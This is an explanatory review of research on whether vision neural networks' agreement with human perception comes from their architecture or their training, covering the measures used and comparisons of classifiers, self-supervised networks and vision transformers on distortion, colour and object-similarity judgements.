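# Does human-like perception emerge from training, or must it be built into a network's architecture?

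## The question, the two answers and how likeness to human perception is measured

An artificial neural network for vision turns an image into numbers and passes them through a series of layers, each of which computes new numbers from the ones before. The strengths of the connections between layers, called weights, determine the output. They start as random values, and training adjusts them slightly, image after image, until the network does some task well, very often naming the object in a photograph. Wichmann and Geirhos (2023), in *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, date the rise of these systems to 2012, when the network AlexNet won a contest on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, after training on 1.2 million of them in 1,000 categories.

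AlexNet and its successors were trained to classify objects in images, but they can also be used to measure how alike two pictures look. A researcher feeds the network a photograph and a blurred copy, records the pattern of activity that each produces in some layer (its representation), and measures the distance between the two patterns. Repeating this with a noisy copy shows which distortion changes the representation more. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (Zhang, Isola and colleagues, 2018) compared such distances with human judgements and found that they ranked the differences roughly as people did, and did so better than formulas that engineers had written for the purpose. It is not obvious why learning to classify objects should have this side effect.

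A network's perceptual alignment is the degree to which its responses to images agree with human perception of the same images. The term does not imply that the network shares human aims or values.

### What could be responsible

Any of several decisions made in designing and training a network might explain its likeness to human perception. One is the architecture, the fixed plan of layers, connections and operations, as opposed to the weights that the network learns. Another is the choice of training images, which researchers sometimes call the visual diet. A third is the objective, the quantity that training improves, such as the share of correct labels or the accuracy with which the network rebuilds a damaged picture. The fourth is supervision, the information that people supply during training as labels, captions or judgements of similarity. In self-supervised learning, the target comes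 from the images themselves instead of from human labels, for instance when the network has to put the shuffled pieces of a photograph back in order.

Objective and supervision are easy to run together, because replacing one set of labels with another changes both. They can come apart. Mehta and Bonner (2026), in *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models*, sorted photographs into a few broad classes by splitting up the representations of an existing network, and then trained new networks to predict those classes. The objective is ordinary classification, but no person wrote the new labels. (People did have a hand in training some of the networks that supplied them, so human influence does not vanish altogether.)

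Architecture matters to the question because it gives a network an inductive bias. Even before training, it makes some things easier for the network to represent and learn than others. Two families of architecture recur throughout this subject, and they differ in their inductive biases.

A convolutional network applies the same small filters at every position of the image. A filter might be a three-by-three grid of weights that responds strongly wherever a dark region borders a light one. Sliding it across the image produces a map of where that feature occurs. Each later layer applies its own filters to the previous layer's maps, so it responds to larger and more complicated arrangements. Because the filters are the same everywhere, the network doesn't have to learn separately what a cat looks like on the left and on the right, as *Deep social neuroscience* explains. *Parallel development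 of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* describes local connections, shared weights and a hierarchy of layers as hardcoded knowledge about the spatial structure of natural images. The design drew on the discovery that neurons early in the visual system respond to small patches of the visual field.

A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and represents each one as a list of numbers. At each layer, the network updates every patch's list with a weighted mixture of the lists from all patches, and the weights depend on what the patches contain. The architecture doesn't make neighbouring patches interact more than distant ones. If nearness matters, the network has to learn that, so its inductive bias about space is weaker.

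Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, point out that most comparisons have used ready-made networks, which vary in objective, architecture and data all at once. This makes it hard to tell which factor causes perceptual alignment. For more control, researchers test an untrained network, whose weights are still random, or train a family of networks that differ in a single factor.

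### The positions

One answer is that the likeness emerges from training. On this view, a network that learns to predict something important about the world from images must pick up regularities that human vision also uses, so its judgements come to resemble human ones. Zhang and colleagues hypothesised that perceptual similarity is a consequence of representations tuned to the structure of the world, rather than a special faculty. If so, many different architectures can produce the likeness when trained on the right images and the right task.

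The rival answer is that the right architecture supplies much of the likeness before training begins. Local filters, repeated across the image and stacked in a hierarchy, already resemble the organisation of the visual cortex. Wang and Ponce (2025) present this idea in *Structure as an inductive bias for brain–model alignment*, a commentary on work by Kazemian, Elmoznino and Bonner. In *Cognitive Neural Architecture Search Reveals Hierarchical Entailment*, Kuhn and colleagues (2025) treat hierarchical structure as a fundamental mechanism of primate vision. Defenders of this answer can accept that training adds something, but they claim that the untrained network is already much closer to human vision than chance would put it.

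Other researchers think both architecture and training matter. Raugel and colleagues hold that the size of the network, the amount of training and the type of image all contribute and alter one another's effects. Hernández Cámara (2025), in *Perceptual Alignment in Artificial Vision*, likewise attributes alignment to a combination of architecture, data, objective and length of training. If these factors interact strongly, there may be no general answer to how much of the likeness is due to architecture, just as one can't say how much of a rectangle's area is due to its width. Researchers can still test how the likeness changes when they vary the architecture and hold the other factors fixed.

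Some researchers doubt that there is much likeness to explain. Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision*, deny that these networks are good models of human object recognition. Wichmann and Geirhos are milder, calling current networks "promising—but not yet adequate" as models of how people recognise objects at a glance. Those who think today's networks fall short disagree about the remedy, and can side with either of the two main answers. *Teaching deep networks to see shape* supports calls for more biologically inspired components, such as competition between neighbouring units. Linsley and Serre (2023), in *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data*, accept that networks often rely on strategies unlike those of humans and think the problem is getting worse as networks grow, but they look for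 the solution in data and learning algorithms.

A likeness to human perception that emerges from training depends on human decisions, just as one due to filter design does. It is unplanned, but people chose the training objective and the photographs, and the photographers pointed their cameras at things that people care about. A single system can also combine the two routes. *From Images to Perception* (2025) studies PerceptNet, which has an architecture modelled on the human visual system. Its developers trained it to reconstruct images without any human judgements of similarity, so whatever agreement with people it shows emerged in training, within that architecture.

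Biologists have long debated a similar question about innate behaviour, and *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* suggests that it is usually better to ask how innate and learned factors interact. Human-like perception in networks could also come from something nearly all of them share. This would be hard to detect by comparing networks, because a comparison can only reveal the effect of something that varies between them. Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, found dimensions of object similarity that recur across networks and that differences in architecture, objective and training data do not explain.

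The dispute matters to scientists because it bears on how to explain human vision. If training for a particular objective produces representations that match human perception, that helps to explain why human representations take the form they do, as *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (2026) argues for face perception. The dispute also matters to engineers, who need to know whether to focus on data, objectives or the network's design.

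### Levels of perception

Human-like perception includes many abilities, and a network may have some without the others, so it helps to distinguish five levels.

In everyday terms, the lowest level is visible distortion. People look at a photograph and a damaged copy and rate the damage, or say which of two damaged copies is closer to the original. The content of the picture stays the same, so knowledge about objects should matter little.

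Measuring thresholds of contrast and colour requires more artificial images. Vision scientists show observers faint striped patterns and find the lowest contrast at which they can detect them. Human sensitivity to light and dark stripes peaks at around three to five cycles per degree, or three to five pairs of stripes within the width of a little finger at arm's length, and falls off for both coarser and finer patterns. Sensitivity to red-green or blue-yellow stripes peaks at coarser patterns. The MacAdam ellipses, another classical result, are regions of colour space within which observers cannot tell the colours from the one at the centre. Hernández Cámara uses a battery of ten such low-level phenomena. One is masking, in which a busy background makes a pattern harder to see, most of all when the stripes of the two run in the same direction. These tests are useful because decades of experiments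 have established how humans respond to them.

Shape and grouping concern how the parts of an image form a whole. One well-known kind of test image shows a cat's outline filled with the texture of elephant skin. People generally answer "cat", whereas many networks answer "elephant". Such images matter because two systems can agree on ordinary photographs, where shape and texture indicate the same object, but disagree when the cues conflict.

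At the level of similarity between objects, the images show different things, and the observer says which are alike. Whether a drum is more like a barrel or a violin depends on appearance, use and category, which people may weigh differently from one occasion to the next. A network that grades blur well may not judge object similarity well. Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022), in *Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations*, note that the representations that best fit judgements of distortion are in the middle layers of small networks, while those that best fit the object judgements used in their paper are in the final layers.

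Researchers also measure likeness at the level of brain responses, by comparing a network's activity with brain activity recorded while people or monkeys view images. They often use two areas: V1, the first cortical stage of vision, and inferior temporal cortex (IT), a late stage that supports object recognition. A match with either area is only indirect evidence about perception, because a brain area may hold information that the observer never uses in a given judgement. Brain and behavioural results therefore need not agree.

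### Four measures

The simplest measure suits distortions. Let *f*(*x*) be the list of numbers that image *x* produces in a chosen layer. The perceptual distance between an original *x* and a distorted copy *x*′ is then the straight-line distance between the two lists:

*d*(*x*, *x*′) = ‖*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′)‖

Hernández-Cámara, Jaén-Lorites and colleagues (2025), in *Do Vision Transformers See Like Humans?*, computed this distance for the image pairs of TID2013, a public dataset with 25 original photographs, 24 types of distortion and five strengths of each, which makes 3,000 pairs with human ratings. They then took the Spearman rank correlation between distances and ratings. To compute it, rank the *n* pairs by network distance, rank them again by human rating, and write *kᵢ* for the gap between the two ranks of pair *i*. If there are no ties,

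ρ = 1 − 6 Σ *kᵢ*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

The rank correlation is 1 when the two orders are identical, −1 when they are reversed and near 0 when they are unrelated. (If high ratings stand for good quality, agreement gives a negative value, and values closer to −1 mean stronger agreement.) The correlation depends only on order, so if people rate three distortions as mild, moderate and severe, and the network's distances are 0.2, 0.3 and 50, it is 1, although nobody would say that the severe distortion looks more than a hundred times worse than the moderate one.

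For similarity between objects, many studies use the odd-one-out task: a person sees three images and picks the one least like the other two. This spares people from having to put a number on similarity, which different people would do on different scales. The main collection of such judgements uses THINGS, a set of images covering 1,854 kinds of object, and the version that Muttenthaler and colleagues used holds 1.46 million responses. A network does not literally choose anything. The researchers compute the similarity of each pair of representations as the cosine of the angle between them,

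*S*ᵢⱼ = (*x*ᵢ · *x*ⱼ) / (‖*x*ᵢ‖ ‖*x*ⱼ‖)

where the top of the fraction multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, and the bottom multiplies their lengths. The pair with the highest cosine counts as the most similar, and the image left over is the network's odd one out. Odd-one-out accuracy is the share of triplets in which it matches the human response. Guessing would yield one in three.

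Here is a made-up case with a layer of only three units. Imagine that the units respond to yellowness, roundness and edibility (real units seldom have such tidy meanings), and that three photographs produce these representations:

lemon = (3, 2, 1), tennis ball = (3, 3, 0), banana = (2, 0, 2)

For the lemon and the tennis ball, the products add up to 9 + 6 + 0 = 15. The length of the lemon's list is √(9 + 4 + 1) = √14, and that of the ball's is √18. The cosine is therefore 15 / (√14 × √18), or about 0.94. The same calculation gives the cosines for the other pairs.

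| Pair | Sum of products | Product of lengths | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lemon, tennis ball | 15 | 15.87 | 0.94 |
| Lemon, banana | 8 | 10.58 | 0.76 |
| Tennis ball, banana | 6 | 12.00 | 0.50 |

The network's odd one out is the banana because the lemon and the tennis ball form the closest pair. A person who thinks of fruit picks the tennis ball, so the triplet counts as a miss.

The network does represent the human distinction, because its third unit separates the fruits from the ball, but that unit has too little influence on the cosine. Multiplying its values by three changes the lists to (3, 2, 3), (3, 3, 0) and (2, 0, 6). The cosine is then 0.81 for lemon and banana and 0.75 for lemon and ball, so the network's odd one out becomes the tennis ball. A measure that uses the representation as it stands can therefore give a different result from one that first adjusts the weight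 of each unit. Neither result is wrong, because the two kinds of measure test different things. The remaining two measures, which researchers use mostly for brain data, differ in the same way.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) fits nothing. The difficulty it addresses is that a network may have thousands of units and a brain scan thousands of voxels (small cubes of tissue), with no telling which unit should correspond to which voxel. RSA avoids the matching problem by comparing patterns only within each system. For every pair of images *i* and *j*, compute how different their patterns *a*ᵢ and *a*ⱼ are, usually as one minus their correlation *r*:

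*D*ᵢⱼ = 1 − *r*(*a*ᵢ, *a*ⱼ)

A hundred images give 4,950 such values, which fill one half of a table that Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014), in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, call the representational dissimilarity matrix. Make one table for the network and one for the brain area, and correlate the two sets of values:

RSA score = ρ(*D*network, *D*brain), over all pairs of images

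The score is high if both systems treat the same pairs as similar. The method also works with a table built from human similarity judgements instead of brain data. Nili and colleagues recommend rank correlation because there is seldom reason to think that distances in a network are strictly proportional to distances in a brain scan. For models that assign the same dissimilarity to many pairs, they prefer a rank correlation called Kendall's τ<sub>A</sub>, because Spearman's measure can favour a crude model of that kind over the true one.

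An encoding model does fit something. It is a linear map that predicts brain responses from a network's activity. Put the network's activity for *n* images in a table *X*, with one row for each image, and the brain responses to the same images in a table *Y*. The fitting procedure that Raugel and colleagues use looks for the weights *W* that make the following sum as small as possible:

‖*Y* − *XW*‖² + λ‖*W*‖²

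The first term is the error of the prediction. The second penalises large weights, with λ setting how severely, so that the map does not simply memorise the noise in the recordings. The score comes from images that played no part in the fitting: it is the correlation between the predicted and the measured responses,

encoding score = *r*(*X*test *W*, *Y*test)

for each voxel or sensor, often averaged over many of them. *Deep Neural Networks Reveal a Gradient in the Complexity of Neural Representations* (2014) sets out the same two-stage scheme, with a convolutional network that turns the image into features and a linear model that turns the features into the response of a voxel.

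In the fruit example, an encoding model may find the edibility unit even if RSA does not. Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues (2023) note in *Statistical inference on representational geometries* that networks usually need the kind of reweighting an encoding model allows to match brain responses well. Reweighting is reasonable because a scanner samples neurons unevenly, and there is no reason to expect a network's features to occur in the same proportions as in the measured responses. But it also calls for care, because a good encoding score shows only that a linear map can extract the information from the network. It doesn't show whether that information dominates the network's own responses, as it may dominate human ones. Neither an encoding score nor an RSA score shows that the network and the brain arrive at their representations by the same steps, so Wichmann and Geirhos distinguish how well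 a model predicts from how much it explains.

### The noise ceiling

No model can score 100% on the odd-one-out task, because people disagree. If 20 of 25 people shown the lemon, the ball and the banana pick the ball, a model that always gives the majority's answer still misses five responses. The noise ceiling is the best score that any model could reach, given that people's responses and brain recordings are not fully consistent. For the THINGS triplets, it is an estimated 67.22%, based on 25 responses to each of 1,000 triplets. Guessing matches 33.3% of responses, so a network that matches 50% is about halfway between guessing and the ceiling.

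A reported ceiling may be a typical person's score rather than the highest score possible. Suppose that in a task with two options, a fraction *p* of people, more than half, choose the same one. A model that always chooses the majority option scores *p*. Zhang and colleagues calculate that a typical person scores only *p*² + (1 − *p*)² against the rest. If *p* is 0.8, the model scores 0.80 and the person 0.68. A network can therefore beat the "human" score without perceiving anything better than people do, because it departs from the majority less often than an individual does.

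With brain data the true limit is unknown, so Nili and colleagues estimate an upper and a lower bound for it. For the upper bound, they average all the subjects' dissimilarity matrices and correlate that average with each subject's own matrix. This overestimates the limit because the average includes that subject's noise. For the lower bound, they correlate each subject's matrix with the average of the others, which underestimates the limit because the average is based on less data. If the best network scores below this range, it fails to capture something about the brain area, and a better model is worth looking for. If it reaches the range but the range is far below 1, the recordings are too noisy to show what is still missing, and a better experiment is needed.

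## Comparisons of existing networks on visible distortions

The idea that human-like perception emerges from training gained much of its support from work on damaged photographs. Engineers who write image compression or restoration software need to measure how bad a picture looks, and for years they relied on simple formulas. The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) depends only on the average squared difference between corresponding pixels, so it ranks damaged copies of a picture in the same order as plain pixel distance. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares local statistics, such as brightness and contrast, in small patches of the two images. Neither matches human judgement very well. Blur, for instance, is obvious to the eye but changes most pixel values only a little.

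### The origin of the emergence claim

Zhang and colleagues wanted to know whether representations inside neural networks would do better. Existing collections of human ratings covered few kinds of damage, so they built a new one, the Berkeley-Adobe Perceptual Patch Similarity dataset (BAPPS), with 484,000 judgements. Some of its distortions are traditional, such as noise, blur, compression and slight warping. Others are artefacts that neural networks leave when they denoise or colour pictures. The rest come from real programs for sharpening, deblurring, colouring and inserting extra frames into video. The image patches measure only 64 by 64 pixels, which limits how much the picture's content influences the judgements.

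In the main task, a person sees an original patch and two distorted versions, and chooses the version closer to the original. A weakness of this task is that people can decide for themselves what counts as close, so one may attend to colour and another to sharpness. Zhang and colleagues therefore ran a second task on just-noticeable differences. A person sees the original for one second and, after a quarter-second gap, another patch for one second, then says whether the two were the same. This question has a correct answer, and a good distance measure should give small distances to pairs that people mistake for identical. Across many measures, scores on the two tasks correlated at 0.93, so the two-choice answers probably reflect more than personal taste.

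To compute a network's distance, Zhang and colleagues refined the straight-line formula. At each position (*h*, *w*) in layer *l*, a convolutional network produces a list of numbers, one from each filter. They scaled every such list to length one, which gives *ŷ*. Then they took the squared difference between the two images at each position, averaged it over the *H* × *W* positions of the layer and added up the layers:

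*d*(*x*, *x*₀) = Σ<sub>*l*</sub> (1 / *H*<sub>*l*</sub>*W*<sub>*l*</sub>) Σ<sub>*h*,*w*</sub> ‖*ŷ*<sub>*l*</sub>(*h*, *w*) − *ŷ*<sub>0,*l*</sub>(*h*, *w*)‖²

Because of the scaling, only the relative strengths of the features at a position affect the difference. Suppose three filters respond to the original with (3, 4, 0), which scales to (0.6, 0.8, 0). If a distorted copy produces (6, 8, 0), the scaled list is the same, so the difference is zero. If it produces (4, 3, 0), the scaled list is (0.8, 0.6, 0) and the squared difference is 0.08.

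The version at the smaller distance counts as the network's choice, and its score for that choice is the share of people who chose the same version. Random guessing scores 50% on average.

| Measure | Artificial distortions | Output of real programs | All test sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical person | 82.6 | 69.5 | 73.9 |
| AlexNet, object labels | 76.8 | 65.0 | 68.9 |
| SqueezeNet, object labels | 78.0 | 64.0 | 68.6 |
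| Self-supervised, image generation (BiGAN) | 76.4 | 64.4 | 68.4 |
| Self-supervised, jigsaw puzzles | 76.8 | 63.8 | 68.1 |
| VGG, object labels | 75.7 | 62.6 | 67.0 |
| Unsupervised, clustering (k-means) | 74.8 | 62.5 | 66.6 |
| Random weights | 70.6 | 61.1 | 64.3 |
| Pixel distance (same order as PSNR) | 68.9 | 60.3 | 63.2 |
| SSIM | 69.7 | 59.8 | 63.1 |

The differences look small because the scale is narrow. Pixel distance scores 63.2 and a typical person 73.9, a gap of 10.7 points. The random network closes about a tenth of that gap, the k-means network about a third and AlexNet about half. The k-means result is striking because that network had no labels and no task, and learned its filters by clustering image data layer by layer.

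Zhang and colleagues concluded that architecture alone does not account for the networks' likeness to human perception, since the random network did so much worse than the trained ones. They also concluded that the likeness does not require human labels, since networks that solved puzzles or generated images roughly matched the classifiers. In their view, "a good feature is a good feature", meaning that features that work well for recognising objects also work well for judging similarity. In support, they compared AlexNet-type networks and found that those with better features for classifying objects also tended to score better on the distortions, with a correlation of 0.64.

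The result is solid, but the size of the lead over the older formulas depends on the test. BAPPS contains warped and shifted patches, which SSIM was not designed to handle. On TID2013, AlexNet only came close to the best formula, FSIMc, which it had beaten by five points on BAPPS. The evidence that architecture hardly matters was also weak in 2018, because the three classifiers were all early-generation convolutional networks.

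### Better classifiers, worse agreement

Later networks classify ImageNet photographs far more accurately than AlexNet, but Kumar, Houlsby and colleagues (2022) found in *Do better ImageNet classifiers assess perceptual similarity better?* that they agree less with people. The opposite would be expected if features that are good for classification were also good for predicting human judgments. The researchers trained 722 classifiers on ImageNet pictures shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels and scored them on BAPPS.

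With standard settings, every modern network had a lower perceptual score than AlexNet, which scored 68.9. One of them, ResNet-18, is an 18-layer residual network (ResNet), which has skip connections that add a layer's input to its output. It classified 52.0% of the pictures correctly and had a perceptual score of 68.5. EfficientNet-B5, a more recent convolutional design, classified 66.3% correctly but had a perceptual score of only 67.2.

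Kumar and colleagues then made the ResNets shallower. A six-layer network had a perceptual score of 69.1, slightly above AlexNet's. Accuracy and perceptual score both fell with fewer than six layers. A three-layer ResNet had about the same perceptual score as a 200-layer one, although their accuracies differed by 45 percentage points.

Agreement therefore follows an inverted U, rising until accuracy reaches roughly 20–40% and then declining. In the depth comparison, agreement and accuracy correlate at −0.84 beyond the peak. Kumar and colleagues found the same curve when they varied the width of the networks, the penalty on large weights or the length of training, and again on TID2013. It also appears within a single training run. ResNet-50 and ResNet-200 reached their best perceptual scores in the first few epochs (passes through the training images), and their scores then dropped whenever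 a change in the training schedule produced a jump in accuracy.

The positive correlation that Zhang and colleagues reported is thus real, but it holds only on the left side of the curve, where classification accuracy is lower. Their main result still stands, since every modern network in the comparison outperformed random weights. The curve also shows that networks develop human-like perception early in training and lose some of it as their classification improves further.

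*Do Modern ImageNet Classifiers Accurately Predict Perceptual Similarity?* (Kumar and Cubuk, 2022) calls the exact reason why better classifiers can score worse on perceptual similarity "a mystery". Networks with low perceptual scores were not consistently less sensitive to the distortions, which counts against the idea that good classifiers learn to ignore damage that doesn't change what an object is. The deeper ResNets scored worse even at their best layer, which counts against the idea that lower layers keep the human-like features while higher ones specialise. The need to make fine distinctions among ImageNet's 1,000 classes, many of them similar, may partly explain the result. When Kumar and colleagues trained on fewer classes, the gap between ResNet-6 and ResNet-200 narrowed but did not close. They also ruled out a greater reliance on fine detail.

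Dropout, which switches off random units during training, lowered both accuracy and agreement. Label smoothing, which makes the target labels less certain, also lowered both, but its effects were weaker. Low accuracy therefore does not itself cause high agreement, and something that usually accompanies high accuracy must reduce agreement.

### Objective, architecture, read-out and training images

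Kumar and colleagues studied only classifiers. Hernández Cámara and three co-authors, in a 2025 article in *Neural Networks*, compared 46 configurations of networks that other groups had trained for 29 tasks. They varied one factor at a time, as far as the available networks allowed, and used AlexNet trained on ImageNet labels as the reference. They computed the rank correlation between distances and ratings for each layer. The ratings came from TID2013 and part of KADID-10k, a larger collection with 81 original photographs and 25 types of distortion.

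AlexNet trained to label objects agreed with people better than versions trained to colour greyscale photographs or to predict clusters of images. A version trained to recognise how far a picture had been rotated did as well as the classifier, but Hernández Cámara notes that its training started from the classifier's weights, so its result is weak evidence about self-supervision. The article also compares versions of a ResNet trained on pictures of buildings for 24 different tasks. Those trained to recognise scenes or label regions by their content agreed with people better than most of those trained to estimate depth or the orientation of surfaces.

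This seems to contradict Zhang and colleagues, who found self-supervised networks about as good as classifiers. The choice of layer may partly explain the difference. In the *Neural Networks* article, an AlexNet trained to solve puzzles matched the classifier in its first layers but fell behind in later ones. Zhang and colleagues added up the distances from several layers, which could hide such a decline.

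To compare architectures, the article tests seven networks trained on the same ImageNet labels. The two oldest, AlexNet and VGG-16, agreed best with human ratings and are also the weakest classifiers. *Analysis of Deep Image Quality Models* (Hernández-Cámara, Vila-Tomas and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, reports accuracies of 56.5% for AlexNet and 71.3% for VGG-16, against 74.9–77.7% for ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B0. The fifth layer of AlexNet had the highest agreement. On TID2013 it beat LPIPS, the version of the network distance that Zhang and colleagues calibrated on human judgements.

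AlexNet matched human ratings best overall, but its performance varied with the image and the type of distortion. It did well on a picture of a door with large smooth areas and much worse on a landscape of forest and mountains, where its correlation with the ratings never rose above 0.8. It also handled changes of contrast poorly. The article takes these errors as a sign that AlexNet lacks one of the best-known properties of early human vision, contrast masking, which is the tendency to overlook damage in busy regions.

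The results also depended on the read-out, the method used to turn a layer's activity into a distance. Straight-line distance between complete representations worked best. Replacing each feature map by its average, or by its average and spread, lowered the agreement. Gram matrices, which record how strongly features occur together regardless of position, lowered it most. Kumar and colleagues had found the reverse, with averages and Gram matrices both raising their scores. Differences between the two datasets may explain the conflict, because BAPPS includes shifted and warped patches. A shift of a few pixels has little effect on human judgments or on measures that ignore position, but it can produce a large distance when representations are compared position by position. If this explanation is right, no single read-out is best, and a ranking of networks may partly reflect how well one read-out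 suits each of them.

To test the effect of training images, the comparison used three versions of AlexNet, each trained on a different dataset. The version trained on ImageNet, which has over a million varied photographs, agreed best with people. Next came Places-365, with ten million pictures of scenes, and then CIFAR-10, with 50,000 small pictures in ten categories. The number of images cannot explain why ImageNet came first, since Places-365 has far more. Variety is a plausible reason, but the datasets also differ in resolution and in the categories the network must learn, so the training objective changes along with the images. The order also does not deserve much weight, because Hernández-Cámara and colleagues had described the differences between the same three datasets as "not big".

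### Vision transformers

In a second study from 2025, Hernández-Cámara and colleagues tested vision transformers from a public collection of more than 50,000 trained models, which differ in size, amount of training and techniques used. For each model they tested, they used the encoder's output to compute distances and correlated these with the TID2013 ratings.

Larger transformers agreed less with people, as did transformers that had seen each image more often. Enlarging the training set from 1.3 million to 13 million images, with the total number of presentations held constant, made almost no difference. Stronger data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images) lowered agreement for every model size. Regularisation (dropout and the random skipping of whole layers) also lowered agreement, most of all after long training.

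The study attributes the harm of repeated exposure to overfitting, in which a network memorises its training examples instead of learning patterns that carry over to new ones. Its own results make this doubtful. If overfitting were the cause, augmentation and regularisation should have helped, since engineers use both to prevent it. With the number of presentations fixed, using ten times as many images also cut repetition to a tenth, yet agreement hardly changed. The total amount of training therefore seems a more likely cause than repetition. Kumar and colleagues also found that accuracy on new images kept rising while agreement fell, which would be unexpected if the networks were overfitting.

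A better guess is that the network becomes too specialised in its task. Kumar and colleagues point out that augmentation fits this explanation, because it trains a network to produce the same output for clean and altered versions of a picture. When they added random noise to the training images, agreement fell sharply on the artificial distortions in BAPPS, some of which are noise.

The choice of layer matters here as well. In the *Neural Networks* article, a vision transformer was most human-like in its first layers and less and less so towards the end. The later study measured distances only at the end of the network, where those of large, heavily trained transformers were less human-like. The early layers of these transformers may still be as human-like as those of small ones.

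### Colour thresholds

Distortion ratings combine many kinds of damage, so a good overall correlation can hide a poor match on any one of them. Ehab, Hernández-Cámara and colleagues examined colour alone in *Do Vision Encoders Exhibit Human-like Color Thresholds?* (July 2026). They tested about 50 trained networks with 18 reference colours at several levels of saturation. They used a standard colour-difference formula, based on human data, to draw a region of human thresholds around each reference colour, similar to a MacAdam ellipse.

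For each reference, they sampled 500 nearby colours, half inside the human region and half outside, and showed each network plain patches of these colours. The network's region was the 250 colours whose representations were closest to the reference's. The score is the number of colours in both regions divided by the number in at least one, so it runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match.

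The best network, AIM-v2, scored about 0.22. Ehab and colleagues conclude that current large-scale training does not produce human-like colour thresholds in any of the architectures. They do report a partial likeness, in that the networks' distances grow faster in some directions of colour space than in others, and these directions often line up with the human ellipses.

The figure of 0.22 is hard to interpret, however. If 250 of the 500 colours were picked at random, on average 125 would fall inside the human region and the two sets together would contain 375 colours, giving a score of 125/375, or about 0.33. By the procedure as described, the best of the 50 networks therefore did worse than chance. That would be odd, because the human region surrounds the reference colour, and almost any sensible distance should favour the colours nearest to it. The actual calculation may have differed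 from the published description. Until someone clears this up, the ranking of the networks is more informative than their absolute scores.

The ranking only partly agrees with the results on distortions. VGG-16 again held its own against much larger and newer networks. But self-supervised networks generally did better than those trained on labels, whereas in the *Neural Networks* article the classifiers led. Networks trained with language appeared at both the top and the bottom. Whether labels help thus seems to depend on the aspect of perception under test. (The training images can matter too: in an experiment on colour discrimination, Hernández Cámara found that they had more effect than a mechanism borrowed from biology.)

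### Is simpler really better?

AlexNet's advantage may come from its older training methods rather than its simple architecture, since longer training and stronger augmentation both lowered the vision transformers' agreement with people. AlexNet dates from 2012 and ConvNeXt, one of the networks it beat, from 2022. In between, networks became deeper and gained skip connections, and engineers began to train them for longer and with heavier augmentation. A comparison of ready-made networks therefore varies architecture and training together.

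Kumar and colleagues trained their own networks, so their data allow a partial test. The table shows perceptual scores after standard training and at the best point in a shorter training run.

| Network | Standard training | Stopped early | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-6 | 69.1 | 69.6 | 0.5 |
| ResNet-50 | 68.2 | 69.7 | 1.5 |
| ResNet-200 | 67.6 | 69.5 | 1.9 |
| Vision transformer B/8 | 67.6 | 68.7 | 1.1 |
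| Vision transformer L/4 | 67.9 | 68.4 | 0.5 |

After standard training, the six-layer ResNet scores 1.5 points higher than the 200-layer one. When each network stops training at its highest score, the gap is only 0.1 points, and ResNet-50 scores slightly higher than both. Depth by itself does not seem to prevent human-like distances. A deep ResNet becomes about as human-like as a shallow one during training, but its score then falls further as training continues.

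Skip connections may also make a network's perception less human-like. The *Neural Networks* article recommends networks without them to engineers who want a perceptual measure, but it also notes that those networks were shallower, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of skip connections from that of depth. When Kumar and colleagues removed the skip connections from ResNets of up to 50 layers, the pattern stayed the same, and the six-layer network and the early-stopped ones still scored highest.

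The vision transformers remain about a point behind the ResNets even when training stops at the best moment. This gap could come from the architecture or from the way Kumar and colleagues measured the two kinds of network. They compared the ResNets' feature maps position by position, but for the transformers they used a single list of numbers that summarises the whole image at each stage.

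## Comparisons of existing networks on which objects look alike

Muttenthaler and colleagues found little relation between how accurately networks classify objects and how well they match people's judgments of which objects are alike. They tested networks on the THINGS triplets, with odd-one-out responses from 5,301 people recruited online. Across all their networks, the correlation between accuracy on ImageNet and agreement with people was only 0.099. The noise ceiling cannot explain why better classifiers gain so little, because it is the same for every network. One might have expected the best classifiers to do well even if they have drifted away from people on blur and noise, because judging which objects are alike takes more knowledge of them than judging damage to a photograph does.

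A correlation this weak could also mean that the odd-one-out task is a poor test of what a network has learned. To check this, Muttenthaler and colleagues made reference triplets from CIFAR-100, a collection of small labelled pictures, and used its broad classes to determine the correct answers. ImageNet accuracy predicted scores on these triplets very well. Better classifiers are therefore better at grouping objects by category, but this does not make their object similarities more human-like.

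### Changing the objective or the architecture

The full set of networks varies in many ways at once, so the claim about causes rests on two smaller comparisons. The first compares ResNet-50 networks that differ only in their training objective, with the other training settings fixed. Agreement with people differs substantially among these networks. The second compares different architectures, all trained with softmax cross-entropy, the standard classification objective, which rewards a network for giving the correct label a high probability. These networks range widely in ImageNet accuracy, yet they agree with people about equally well. Networks with more weights did not agree with people better than smaller ones did.

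The training objective also affected how closely self-supervised networks agreed with people. In contrastive training, a network learns to represent two altered copies of a picture alike and to keep them apart from other pictures. SimCLR and MoCo-v2, which learn this way, agreed with people more than Barlow Twins, SwAV and VICReg, which learn from matching copies without contrasting them with other pictures, although those three were more accurate on ImageNet. Networks trained on jigsaw puzzles or rotated pictures agreed with people much less than either group, although a jigsaw network had almost matched the classifiers on the distortions that Zhang and colleagues collected.

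Muttenthaler and colleagues found the same pattern in two datasets from another task, in which people arrange pictures on a screen, placing similar ones closer together. Each dataset came from 20 participants, who arranged 118 pictures in one and 144 in the other. Because this task is so different from the triplet task, the result is unlikely to be an artifact of using triplets.

The effect of the training objective is less clear. For ordinary softmax classifiers, the output layer, which holds one score per label, matched people's judgments better than the layer before it. For other objectives, the earlier layer was often the better match. A fitted linear transformation shrank the differences between objectives, while architecture and size still made no visible difference. This suggests that some objectives give human-relevant features more weight in the final layers, and that networks trained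 with other objectives often contain those features too.

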